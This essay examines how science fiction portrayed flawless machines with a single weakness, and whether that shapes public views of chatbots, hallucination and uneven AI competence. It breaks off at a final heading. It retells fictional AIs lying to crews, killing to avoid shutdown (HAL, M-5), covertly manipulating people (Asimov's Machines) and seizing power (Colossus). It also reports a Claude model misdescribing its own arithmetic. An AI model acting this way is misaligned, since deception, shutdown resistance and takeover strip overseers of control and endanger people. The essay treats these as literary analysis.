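# Flawless machines in science fiction and the public's view of today's AI

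## The claim and the background to it

Thinking machines have been a subject of fiction since at least 1872, when Samuel Butler published the novel *Erewhon*, and a few are now household names. HAL 9000 runs the spacecraft in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). It seems to the crew to run the ship perfectly, until conflicting orders lead it to kill nearly all of them. Stories like this one portray a capable machine as making no errors in its work, apart from the one failure that drives the plot (a *flawless machine*). People can beat it only through one flaw, usually a contradiction, a conflict of orders or a missing human quality (its *single weakness*).

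The AI that people now use at home and at work looks different from the flawless machines of science fiction. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the public has had a growing range of *AI products*, meaning AI systems that ordinary people use, such as chatbots, search summaries and personal agents. A chatbot can summarise a real book well and then write an equally fluent summary of a book that does not exist.

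Some writers think the old stories explain how people react to the new products. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, an article for National Geographic, credits HAL with shaping how people think about machines that talk, and suggests that the public is now trying to make sense of AI with HAL, C-3PO and similar characters in mind. The novelist and former film critic John Scalzi, in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, calls today's chatbots a great disappointment for people who got their idea of AI from film and television. There are really three claims in this:

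1. Science fiction usually showed capable machines as flawless but for a single weakness.
2. Those stories shaped what people expected of real machines.
3. Those expectations affect how people see AI products now.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Even if a count of stories found that flawless machines were rare, fiction could still have shaped expectations, because one famous film may have more influence than many forgotten ones. If flawless machines appeared in nearly every story, people might still have got their expectations elsewhere, for instance from pocket calculators, which do arithmetic reliably. And an expectation that somebody took from a film in 1968 may have little effect once that person uses a chatbot every day and has seen its mistakes.

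The claim about AI products also leaves the direction of the effect open. A person who expects machines to be flawless might lose patience with a chatbot after its first mistake, or might believe a false answer without checking it. These effects are nearly opposite, so knowing that fiction "influences" attitudes to AI isn't much use without knowing how.

There are also rival explanations that don't depend on films. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor who studies machine and human intelligence, asks why most people think of chatbots as minds, and points to their fluent language, their use of "I" and the term "artificial intelligence" itself. The computer scientist John McCarthy pushed for that name in the 1950s, while two of the field's other founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, preferred "complex information processing".

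Commentators disagree about how capable fictional machines are. Scalzi says the machines of cinema were never dimwitted and that real AI falls far short of them. Andres Guadamuz, who writes the blog TechnoLlama, says most fictional AI is "dumber and less useful than any frontier AI model in 2026". They disagree partly because they wrote at different times. Scalzi wrote a few months after the release of the 2024 film *Atlas*, not long after Google's AI had recommended glue as a pizza topping, and he rated the AI of the day below a chicken. Guadamuz wrote in July 2026 and had much stronger models to compare.

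The larger problem is that Scalzi and Guadamuz are both discussing how clever the machines were, which is a separate question from whether they were flawless. A ship's computer that only answers the crew's questions can be dull and still never give a wrong answer. A robot that improvises and lies, as C-3PO does in *Star Wars*, could be wrong about a great deal. Resolving their disagreement would therefore leave the claim about flawless machines open.

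### Rule-based programs and language models

The word "AI" covers two different ways of getting a machine to answer a question. In a *rule-based program*, people write out the instructions and the computer follows them. Mid-century science fiction writers knew only this kind of computer. Today's chatbots are based on *language models*, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Nobody writes out the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

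A programmer can make a computer add by writing down the method that schools teach. To add 36 and 59, the program adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. (Real computers work in binary, but the principle is the same.) The program follows the same steps for any other pair of numbers, and it gives 95 for this pair every time. If the programmer forgot the carrying step, the program would give 85, and it would make the same kind of mistake in every sum that needs a carry. Someone reading the instructions could find the gap and fix it with one more line.

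A language model adds 36 and 59 in a different way. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a Claude model doing this sum ran separate processes side by side. One made a rough estimate of the total, and another calculated the exact last digit, 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105), so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95.

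No programmer chose that method. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the 1. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them separately, without that help.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a text. Mitchell gives the example of a text that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then compares this output with the word that really came next, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, so that the right word becomes more probable. Developers repeat this over huge quantities of web pages, books and transcripts. OpenAI's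 GPT-3, an early model, had about 175 billion parameters. Further training turns the model into a chatbot. In one common form, workers pick the best of several replies to the same request, and developers use those choices to train the model again.

When a rule-based program makes an error, someone can in principle find the faulty instruction or data, although the search can take a long time in a large program. A language model has no line of instructions for adding or for recalling a date that someone could correct. Anthropic's researchers write that they do not understand how models do most of what they do, and their method for looking inside took a few hours of human work even on a prompt of some tens of words.

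Rule-based systems can also be powerful. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, won by trying out enormous numbers of moves. Mitchell described it to Stone as a "brute force search machine". Universities taught similar methods as AI for decades. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, remembers AI classes in the early 1990s built on search techniques that would have failed in serious use.

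According to *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the journal *SFRA Review*, recent science fiction features plenty of AI but has been slow, "even reluctant", to reflect machine learning, the broad family of methods used to build language models.

### Hallucination and uneven competence

A *hallucination* is a fluent false statement that a language model presents as fact. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday and the doctoral dissertation title of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. It gave three different answers to each question, all wrong.

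A rule-based program that looks up birthdays in a list would behave differently. If Kalai is on the list, the program prints the date. If not, it prints a message that there is no entry. If somebody typed the wrong date into the list, the program prints that same wrong date every time. Each of the chatbot's dates looked like a correct answer, and a reader could tell that something was wrong only by asking again. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. It reported that its GPT-5 model hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but had not stopped.

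*Uneven competence*, which researchers often call "jagged intelligence", is great strength at some tasks together with failure at others that people find no harder. The AI Index 2026, Stanford University's annual AI survey, includes two results that illustrate it, both highlighted in a summary by the United Nations University. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yet the best model on a test called ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people.

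That clock score may well be out of date, since models improve from month to month, but their performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 about its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model for its users. This is a weaker example than the clocks, because such code is hard for people too.

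AI's uneven abilities confuse people because they judge it as they judge each other, and a person who can prove difficult theorems can surely tell the time. Mitchell points out that one skill is often a good guide to similar skills in humans, but not in AI. A user who has watched a chatbot do something brilliant has therefore learned less than they think about how it will handle the next question. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, concludes in Stone's article that because machine abilities grow so unevenly, there may never be one moment at which AI reaches the human level.

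### What AI can do in December 2026

A machine can be prone to error and still be very capable. In its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI has also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had resisted proof since 1859. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space.

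The Riemann proof involved both kinds of machine, an AI that can make mistakes and a checker that follows fixed rules. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it came as 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from definitions, assumptions and earlier results, so it would have rejected any step that Claude had hallucinated.

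Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran four separate checks on the files and found no errors. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified the proof as correct after it had passed several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows how much mathematicians have come to rely on proof checkers such as Lean. OpenAI gave two arguments, and one of them has a Lean proof, which is enough to establish the result. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the other argument used methods from Morrison's own earlier research. That argument had no Lean proof yet, so Morrison joked that "maybe it is nonsense!" and invited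 readers to have their AIs write one. Most questions people ask AI products have no equivalent check. Someone who asks a chatbot for a person's birthday has to look the date up elsewhere or trust the reply.

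## Fictional machines that do not make mistakes

Calling a fictional machine flawless can mean that it is accurate (every answer it gives is right), reliable (it never breaks down), or broad (it is good at everything). A machine can have one of these qualities without the others. A pocket calculator is accurate, but it stops working when its battery dies and does little besides arithmetic. An adding program that lacks the carrying step is perfectly reliable, but it gets the same sums wrong every time. A chatbot is far broader than either, but some of its answers are false.

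Claims that a machine in science fiction is flawless are mostly about its accuracy, and only at its own job. A computer that only forecasts the weather counts as flawless if its forecasts always come true, but a robot with many skills does not if it keeps making mistakes in one of them, such as cooking. Reliability matters mainly because a machine that is breaking down may give wrong answers before it stops answering.

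A flawless machine need not be obedient, kind or like a person. *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy* (Szczerbakiewicz, 2026), an article on HAL, opens with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws don't require the robot to be right, so it could keep all three and still miscount. A machine that aims missiles perfectly isn't kind to anyone. The computer of the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek* is hardly like a person, and Steve Anderson's *Star Trek (1966-69)* points out that the series never conceived of it as an AI or gave it a name.

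Characters may believe a machine is flawless before the plot shows that it isn't, so a critic who counts flawless machines by what characters say will get a higher number than one who counts by what happens in the story.

### HAL 9000

Early in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, two of the astronauts watch a television interview over a meal. The BBC interviewer says that HAL, the ship's computer, can reproduce most of what the human brain does, much faster and more reliably. HAL goes further in the dialogue transcribed in Filmsite's *2001*, saying that no computer in its series has ever made a mistake or distorted information, and that all of them are "by any practical definition of the words, foolproof and incapable of error". The film then shows HAL's broad abilities as it runs the ship, wins at chess, comments on an astronaut's drawings and reads lips.

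An attentive viewer could doubt HAL even before anything goes wrong. When HAL announces its winning line at chess, it gives the queen's move as "Bishop Three". It should have said "Bishop Six", because in the notation it is using, each player counts the rows from their own side of the board. Frank Poole, the astronaut playing against it, glances at the board, agrees and resigns. Filmsite interprets the error as a hint of those to come, though it may just be the filmmakers' mistake.

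HAL also has orders to conceal the real purpose of the mission, which it alone among the waking crew knows. Yet it tells Dave Bowman, the mission commander, that it can't shake off a suspicion that there is something odd about the mission. This is a lie, or close to one, and it contradicts what HAL has just told the BBC, that its series never distorts information.

Then HAL reports a fault in the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth, and predicts that it will fail completely within 72 hours. Bowman goes outside and replaces the unit, but finds nothing wrong with the old one when he tests it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail so that they can trace the cause. Mission Control then reports that its own 9000 computer, HAL's twin, disagrees with HAL about the fault.

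If no 9000 computer can make a mistake, two of them working from the same data can't disagree, so if two do disagree, either one is wrong or somebody has given them different data. HAL chooses the second explanation, saying that the discrepancy "can only be attributable to human error", as such things always have been. The same defence would excuse any mistake, so a computer's record would stay perfect as long as people were blamed for every discrepancy.

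Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk where they think HAL can't hear. Poole has a bad feeling, but Bowman cites the perfect record of the 9000 series, which Poole says sounds like "famous last words". Bowman's better argument is that HAL itself proposed putting the unit back, and a computer that was wrong would hardly suggest the surest way of proving it. Poole replies that this holds only if HAL knows it is wrong. An honest machine that was mistaken would propose the same test, so the proposal is evidence of HAL's honesty but not much evidence of its accuracy.

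They agree to run the test anyway. If the unit doesn't fail, that one proven error will be enough for them to cut off HAL's higher functions and leave the automatic systems running, because HAL controls every part of the ship and they see no safe way to keep a faulty computer in charge. But HAL has read their lips through the window and kills Poole when he goes out to replace the unit, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

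The film therefore leaves open whether HAL was mistaken about the antenna or lying about it. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, settled the matter in his novel of the same name. In the book, Hal says "I am incapable of making an error" (quoted in Shmoop's *2001*). According to LitCharts' *2001*, Hal's guilt about having to conceal the mission's aims from the crew leads him to make a real error about the AE-35 unit. Clarke calls the cause a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth".

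Kubrick gave a different explanation in *The Film Director as Superstar*, telling Gelmis that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". The two accounts are compatible, since Clarke's explains the wrong prediction and Kubrick's explains what HAL did after people noticed it.

*Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in an early screenplay, Mission Control concluded that HAL's programming to tell the truth was incompatible with its instructions to lie. In another draft, partly reproduced in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a second HAL speaks up during the disconnection and calls the first one "dangerously unreliable". Kubrick cut this material, and many viewers probably know about the conflict between HAL's orders from the novel or from Clarke's 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which HAL's designer works it out.

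In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) considers HAL's supposed immunity to error the weakest point in Clarke's story. The name HAL comes from "heuristic" and "algorithmic". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves time by leaving possibilities out. A chess program with a heuristic might examine only the moves that look promising, and so occasionally miss the winning one. Dennett says the idea of a foolproof heuristic computer verges on self-contradiction. He thinks the phrase "by any practical definition of the words" makes HAL's claim to be foolproof defensible, since a machine can be extremely reliable without being infallible. He also quotes Alan Turing, who argued in the 1940s that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

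*2001* criticises the belief that HAL is accurate and reliable, but nothing in the story suggests that HAL was bad at any ordinary task. Bowman defeats it by climbing into its memory and removing the modules by hand, rather than by outwitting it with a paradox, as heroes do in some other stories. If Clarke's explanation is right, HAL was partly right to blame human error, since people had given it orders that it couldn't reconcile.

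### The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict"

In Asimov's 1950 story, everybody agrees at the start that something has gone wrong, but it turns out that nothing has. In 2052 four vast computers, the Machines, direct the world economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about some small failures. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is underproducing and a food plant in Tientsin has laid men off.

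Vincent Silver, head of research at the company behind the Machines, insists that they can't be in error but admits that no human could check. Mathematicians designed a robot brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and repeated this until they had the Machines ten steps later. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley looks for a human fault. He first suspects false data, but Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, explains that a Machine checks each fact against all the others it holds. If someone told it that Iowa's average July temperature was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to answer. Byerley next suspects that people are ignoring the Machines' instructions. He finds that the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he proposes to outlaw it.

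The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him he has it backwards, because a Machine takes disobedience into account in its calculations. If a manager always makes a tenth less than he is told to, and the world needs 90 tons, the Machine will ask him for 100. The Society can't be causing the errors, so the Machines must intend them. They protect humanity as a whole and judge that losing the Machines would harm it, so they are easing their opponents out of power as gently as they can. A Deseret News commentary on Asimov (2026) calls the errors "pesky glitches" and notes that they fell hardest on people and companies connected with the Society.

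In this story, it is less clear what "every answer is right" means. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer on the canal, had a cave-in and swore that the Machine had given him different figures the first time. If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth, and the Machine gave him the wrong figures for the canal to get rid of him. The Machines' overall plan is accurate, but a person who asks a question may get a false answer, like the manager who is told "100" when the world needs 90.

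The Machines are more limited than people in the story assume. Mackenzie warns Byerley against the "great error" of thinking that the Machine knows all. Experienced cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, but they can't say what they are feeling for, so nobody can turn their judgment into data for the Machine. Calvin says that the Machines have no personality. They are benevolent towards humanity in general, but they aren't very obedient.

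The story does present the Machines as accurate, though. Calvin calls her explanation a guess, based on a lifetime with robots, and Byerley objects that she can't know, but nobody offers a better one. By the end, neither of them doubts that the Machines are right, and they disagree about whether the result is horrible or wonderful. The Machines have no weakness to exploit and nobody can beat them, so they are flawless without the usual single failure.

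A sceptical reader can still notice that no observation could count against the belief that the Machines make no mistakes, whereas Bowman and Poole had a test that could have shown HAL was wrong. A plain mistake by the Machines would look exactly like part of a subtle plan, and only the Machines could tell which it was, but they decline to say.

### "The Machine That Won the War"

Eleven years later Asimov told nearly the opposite story, as a joke. Earth has just won a war against an alien enemy, and people credit Multivac, a giant computer that supposedly directed the whole effort. Three of the men who ran the war discuss the victory, and one after another they admit that the computer does not deserve the credit.

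John Henderson, the chief programmer, knew that the incoming data was unreliable, so he quietly altered it by intuition before it reached Multivac. Max Jablonsky, who handled the output, knew that Multivac itself wasn't working properly. Like Henderson, he couldn't say so, and he adjusted the results by intuition. Lamar Swift, who made the final decisions, distrusted the reports that reached him, calling them a "manmade interpretation of manmade data". He made the hard choices by flipping a coin, which he describes to the other two as a much older computing device.

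None of the three meanings of "flawless" fits Multivac. It was out of order, its inputs were partly invented and its outputs partly rewritten, and even a perfect computer would have given poor answers with Henderson's data. "The Evitable Conflict" assumes that Mackenzie's screening system keeps out bad data, whereas Multivac's data is bad because frightened or ambitious people supply it.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War", everyone else goes on believing in the machine because the men who knew better each hid their own corrections. Neither Henderson nor Jablonsky knew what the other was doing. Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) reads the confessions as driven by guilt, while Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) compares the story's structure to that of a joke. The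 two readings are compatible, since the joke depends on each man having been ashamed of the same thing.

The story plainly mocks faith in the computer, but it also casts doubt on human judgement. Henderson and Jablonsky's careful intuitions had no more effect on Swift's hardest decisions than Multivac did, and Earth still won. In *Dystopian Visions*, Freedman (2024), who writes about computing in schools, draws a milder lesson from the story and admits that he leaves some room for human adjustment in his own spreadsheets. A reader who remembered only the title might well list Multivac among the flawless machines.

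### "Court Martial"

*Court Martial* (Green, 2005) retells a *Star Trek* episode, first broadcast in February 1967, in which the trusted machine is a record-keeper. During a violent storm in space, Captain Kirk jettisons a pod with an officer, Ben Finney, apparently still inside. Kirk says he did it only after going to red alert, which was Finney's warning to get out, but the ship's computer logged that he did it before the alert. Kirk goes on trial for negligence and perjury, with his word against the log.

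Spock, the ship's science officer, testifies that he knows of no malfunction in the computer, but that it is inaccurate all the same. He bases this on knowing Kirk, who he says doesn't panic or act from malice. The prosecutor gets him to admit that this is only an opinion. She is right on the evidence so far, because the computer has no known fault, its record contradicts a man who has every motive to lie, and the witness vouching for him is his friend.

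Spock then finds better evidence by playing chess with the computer. He wrote its chess program and should manage a draw at best, yet he wins game after game. He can't check the log directly, because Finney is gone and nobody else saw what happened, so he tests the computer on a task where he already knows how well it should do. Something has changed the program, and as *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015) recounts, only Kirk, Spock and Finney could have changed it. Finney, the records officer, has held a grudge against Kirk for years.

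Before the court will act on this, Kirk's lawyer, Samuel Cogley, has to persuade it to move to the *Enterprise*. He accuses the judges of raising the machine above people and, in words quoted by The Legal Geeks (2012), speaks for "a humanity fading in the shadow of the machine". The court agrees, and Kirk clears the ship of nearly everyone and listens for the heartbeats of those still aboard. He finds an extra one because Finney is alive and in hiding, having faked his death to ruin Kirk.

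The computer in the *Star Trek* episode "Court Martial" is reliable in the sense that nothing in it has broken, but it is inaccurate because a person has altered it. Nobody in the episode claims that it is good at everything. As Cogley's speech makes clear, the script criticises the court's habit of believing the log over the captain. It criticises the computer much less. Anderson argues that the ship's computer in *Star Trek* does only what people have programmed it to do, so any bad behaviour is their fault, and "Court Martial" fits that description. HAL's excuse that a discrepancy must be due to human error would have been correct here.

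Even the proof of Kirk's innocence depends on the ship's computer. To find Finney, Kirk uses it to amplify sound until every heartbeat on board is audible. The judges believe what they hear, although they have just learned that someone tampered with the computer's records.

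## The one weakness that defeats the machine

In the *Star Trek* episode "The Apple", Captain Kirk's crew meet Vaal, a computer that the local people worship, and stop it by firing all the ship's phasers at it. *What Does God Need with a Computer?*, an article on the official *Star Trek* site, treats this as the exception, because Kirk usually talks such computers to death. A machine's single weakness lies in how it thinks, so a person who finds it may not need a weapon. Vaal's defeat doesn't reveal such a weakness, since enough firepower will destroy any machine.

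The flaw can make the machine go wrong, give people a way to stop it, or both. HAL's conflicting orders only made it go wrong, and Bowman still had to remove its memory by hand. The weaknesses that writers gave their machines were mostly contradictions, conflicts between rules, purposes that somebody could turn against the machine, and lessons it could learn. These overlap, and they often come from the lack of a human quality such as judgement or compassion.

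### Contradiction

Gordon R. Dickson's story "The Monkey Wrench" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in August 1951. Cary Harmon, a lawyer, visits Burke McIntyre, who works alone at a weather station in the mountains of Venus. A computer, the Brain, takes the measurements, sends them to headquarters and keeps the station warm enough to live in. McIntyre is sure that nothing can break the Brain, so Harmon bets that he can break it in a minute.

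McIntyre has already explained that the Brain has twenty banks of circuits, and that when a problem is too big for one bank, idle banks take on part of it. He admits that a strange enough problem could in theory occupy all twenty and crowd out everything else, but he isn't worried, because the Brain would keep thinking until it had the answer.

Harmon tells the Brain that it must reject what he is now saying, because "all the statements I make are incorrect". The Brain locks up, and Harmon wins. McIntyre gets angrier and angrier as Harmon explains the trick, because the Brain also ran the heating. There is a blizzard outside, and both men will probably freeze.

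Harmon's sentence isn't quite a paradox. It can't be true, because then it would be incorrect, but it can be false if Harmon has ever made a correct statement. The Brain could have answered that he was wrong and returned to its weather work. Its more serious fault is that one question can take over every bank, leaving none to run the heating. Schlock Value's *Monkey Wrench* (2019), a disappointed review, points out that a computer user today would kill the stuck process or restart the machine. The reviewer half-seriously suggests reading the story as satire, in which nobody gave the Brain a restart button because it was supposed to be infallible.

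In the *Star Trek* episode "The Changeling", first broadcast in September 1967, a space probe called Nomad believes that it is perfect. Nomad left Earth in the early 2000s to look for new life. A meteor damaged it, and it merged with Tan Ru, an alien probe built to sterilise soil samples. The combined machine looks for life and kills any that it finds imperfect, and it has already killed some four billion people. It spares the *Enterprise* only because it mistakes Kirk for its creator, Jackson Roykirk.

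Reactor's *The Changeling*, a review by Eugene Myers and Torie Atkinson, quotes the exchange in which Kirk destroys it. His argument goes like this:

1. Nomad agrees that it must sterilise everything that is in error, without exception.
2. Roykirk is dead, and Nomad has mistaken Kirk for him, which is an error.
3. Nomad failed to notice the mistake and failed to sterilise itself for it, which makes three errors.
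4. Nomad must therefore sterilise itself.

Kirk finally shouts, "Execute your prime function!" By then Nomad is repeating the word "error", and the crew beam it into space just before it blows up.

This argument contains no paradox. If Nomad accepts the rule and the facts, the conclusion follows, and it contradicts Nomad's belief that it is perfect. Critics have mostly objected to the second step. Atkinson asks why Nomad doesn't decide that Kirk, being imperfect, is the one in error. Keith DeCandido, who wrote the *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, adds that Nomad had already stopped taking Kirk's orders and had no reason to believe him. The objection is a good one, but asking for evidence would not have helped Nomad, because Spock had already found Roykirk's name in the ship's records, which would have shown that Kirk was telling the truth.

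An earlier draft of the script relied on a missing human quality instead. Kirk fed the probe all the literature in the ship's computer at high speed, and it destroyed itself because it couldn't cope with so much illogic. Kirk does use a true paradox in "I, Mudd", where he helps disable an android called Norman with the liar paradox, in which a speaker says he is lying. Schlock Value counts seven episodes in which Kirk breaks a computer by argument, about 9% of those he appears in.

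### Conflicting rules

In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot malfunctions without anyone trying to defeat it. Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan are on Mercury, and their life support will soon fail unless they get more selenium. They send the robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool, and he doesn't come back. They find him running in a huge circle around the pool, quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

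In this story, Asimov's laws act more like forces of different strengths than a strict ranking. If the Second Law, obedience, always outranked the Third, self-protection, Speedy would have gone to the pool whatever the danger. But Donovan gave the order casually, so it pulls Speedy only weakly towards the selenium. Speedy was expensive, so his makers strengthened the Third Law, and the danger near the pool pushes him away strongly.

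An example with invented numbers shows why he runs in a circle. Suppose the order always pulls him in with a strength of 4, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 12 divided by his distance in kilometres. At 4 kilometres the push is 3, so he goes closer. At 2 kilometres it is 6, so he backs away. The two balance at 3 kilometres, where he can keep circling for as long as his power lasts.

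The men order Speedy back, but his brain is too tangled to take new orders. They put oxalic acid, which could destroy him, in his path, and he settles into a different route. In the invented numbers, this is like raising the 12 to 20, which moves the balance point to 5 kilometres. Powell finally walks out into the deadly heat himself. The First Law, which protects people, is much stronger than the other two, so Speedy comes to save him.

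HAL's orders conflict in a similar way, with far worse results. Speedy recovers because one of his rules can override the others. In Asimov's earlier story "Liar!" (1941), the robot will hurt somebody whether it lies, tells the truth or says nothing. Every choice breaks the First Law, and its mind collapses.

### A purpose turned against the machine

Landru, the computer in *Star Trek*'s "The Return of the Archons" (February 1967), does what its builder asked, and the result is horrible. According to TrekCore, a *Star Trek* fan site, a scientist also called Landru built it to guide his people towards peace, and gave it his thoughts and memories but not his wisdom. It now controls the minds of nearly everyone on the planet, which has no war or crime apart from an outbreak of mass violence called the Red Hour.

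The computer Landru exists for the good of "the Body", meaning the whole society. When Kirk and Spock find it behind a wall, it tells them that it maintains peace and keeps creativity for itself. Spock replies that the Body will die without creativity. If he is right, Landru is killing the society it exists to protect. Kirk tells it that it is the evil it was meant to destroy, and Reactor's *The Return of the Archons* describes it calling out for help as it dies.

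Landru gives in too easily. The Body had survived for centuries without creativity, so the computer could have asked Spock what he meant by dying. Spock is making a judgement about what makes a society worth having, and Landru accepts it as if it were a fact about public health. Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated* calls Kirk's method ridiculous and blames the writers' ignorance of basic computer science. That criticism is fair if Landru is a rule-based program, because nothing a visitor says can rewrite its instructions. But Landru can follow an argument and change its mind, so it can also lose an argument. A reader commenting on the Reactor page thought the real problem was that these computers accept information from just about anybody, and compared Kirk to a computer virus.

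The M-5 in "The Ultimate Computer" (March 1968) is much harder to stop. Dr Richard Daystrom designed it to run a starship with almost no crew, and it wins its first mock battle easily. Then it destroys an unmanned freighter for no apparent reason. When the crew try to switch it off, it protects itself with a force field and kills an engineer who tries to unplug it. Spock and the chief engineer, Scotty, cut its navigation circuits, then find that it has moved its controls elsewhere and left the old circuits looking active to waste their time. In the next war game it treats four friendly ships as real attackers and kills everyone aboard the *Excalibur*.

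Kirk asks the M-5 why it must survive. It answers that it will protect people by replacing them in dangerous work. He asks whether it must murder to survive, and it says it cannot murder, because "Murder is contrary to the laws of man and God." When Kirk points to the dead crew of the *Excalibur* and gets it to accept that the penalty for murder is death, the M-5 shuts itself down.

Critics explain this defeat in different ways. In *Star Trek (1966-69)*, Anderson blames the machine's poor grasp of context, lack of human intuition and overly literal reading of its programming. This explains why the M-5 fires on ships that are only taking part in an exercise, but not why it gives up. *Malfunction and Transcendence* (Mckee, 2023), a study of religious themes in *Star Trek*, argues that Kirk convinces the M-5 that its own programming requires its death. Daystrom had modelled the machine on his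 own mind, and it seems to have taken on his beliefs about murder. A machine with no human qualities would presumably have felt no guilt and kept firing.

In *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Atkinson and Myers, 2010), Atkinson wonders why nobody tried talking to the M-5 before it attacked the ships. But Kirk's argument depends on a murder that the machine can't excuse. Before the attack it had killed only the engineer, and Daystrom had explained that death as an accident.

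### A lesson the machine can learn

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the American military has handed control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called WOPR, which continually simulates wars. David Lightman, a teenage hacker, thinks he has broken into a games company and starts a game called "Global Thermonuclear War". WOPR can't tell a simulation from a real war. It shows the military a Soviet attack that isn't happening, and when they decide not to strike back, it starts working out the launch codes to fire the missiles itself. Nobody dares to disconnect it, because the missiles will launch if it goes dead.

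David and WOPR's creator, Stephen Falken, get it to play noughts and crosses against itself. A player who makes no mistakes can always force at least a draw, so WOPR plays game after game without a winner. It then runs through all its plans for nuclear war and finds no winner there either. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and suggests a game of chess.

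Noughts and crosses teaches WOPR that some games can't be won, but it doesn't prove that nuclear war is one of them. WOPR has to test that by running its own simulations. If one of these had shown a clear American victory, Falken's lesson might have got everybody killed. WarGames avoids the problem by making every simulation end badly for both sides.

WOPR's weakness is that it can't tell when a game is pointless, and it stops being dangerous once it learns to. Unlike Nomad and Landru, it survives, and it probably understands war better than before.

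### A machine that nobody beats

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, begins much like these stories. Dr Charles Forbin has built Colossus to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies, and the President calls it "the perfect defense system". It soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two develop a language no human can follow. When the governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile. The governments back down, but the computers intercept only one of the two missiles.

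Forbin's team then look for a weakness. One programmer proposes altering an ordinary test program to overload Colossus, much the same plan as Harmon's in "The Monkey Wrench". The plan fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible shot. Forbin thinks that Colossus depends entirely on its missiles, so the two governments secretly begin to replace the triggers with fakes. Colossus has been watching all along. It sets off two missiles where they stand, killing thousands, and announces that it will rule the world for humanity's own good. It expects people to love it in time. The film ends with Forbin's answer, "Never!"

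Forbin is right that Colossus would be powerless without its missiles, but that is true of any armed dictator and isn't a flaw in how the machine thinks. Kirk's kind of argument wouldn't work on Colossus either, because its purpose is to prevent war. If a visitor told Colossus that it had killed thousands of people, it would answer that war would have killed far more. Landru and the M-5 lose because they have failed by a standard they accept, whereas Colossus believes it has succeeded.

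In Jones's sequels, people bring Colossus down with help from Martians. The Martians explain in *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) that they wanted it out of the way so they could take half of the Earth's oxygen.

### "Does not compute"

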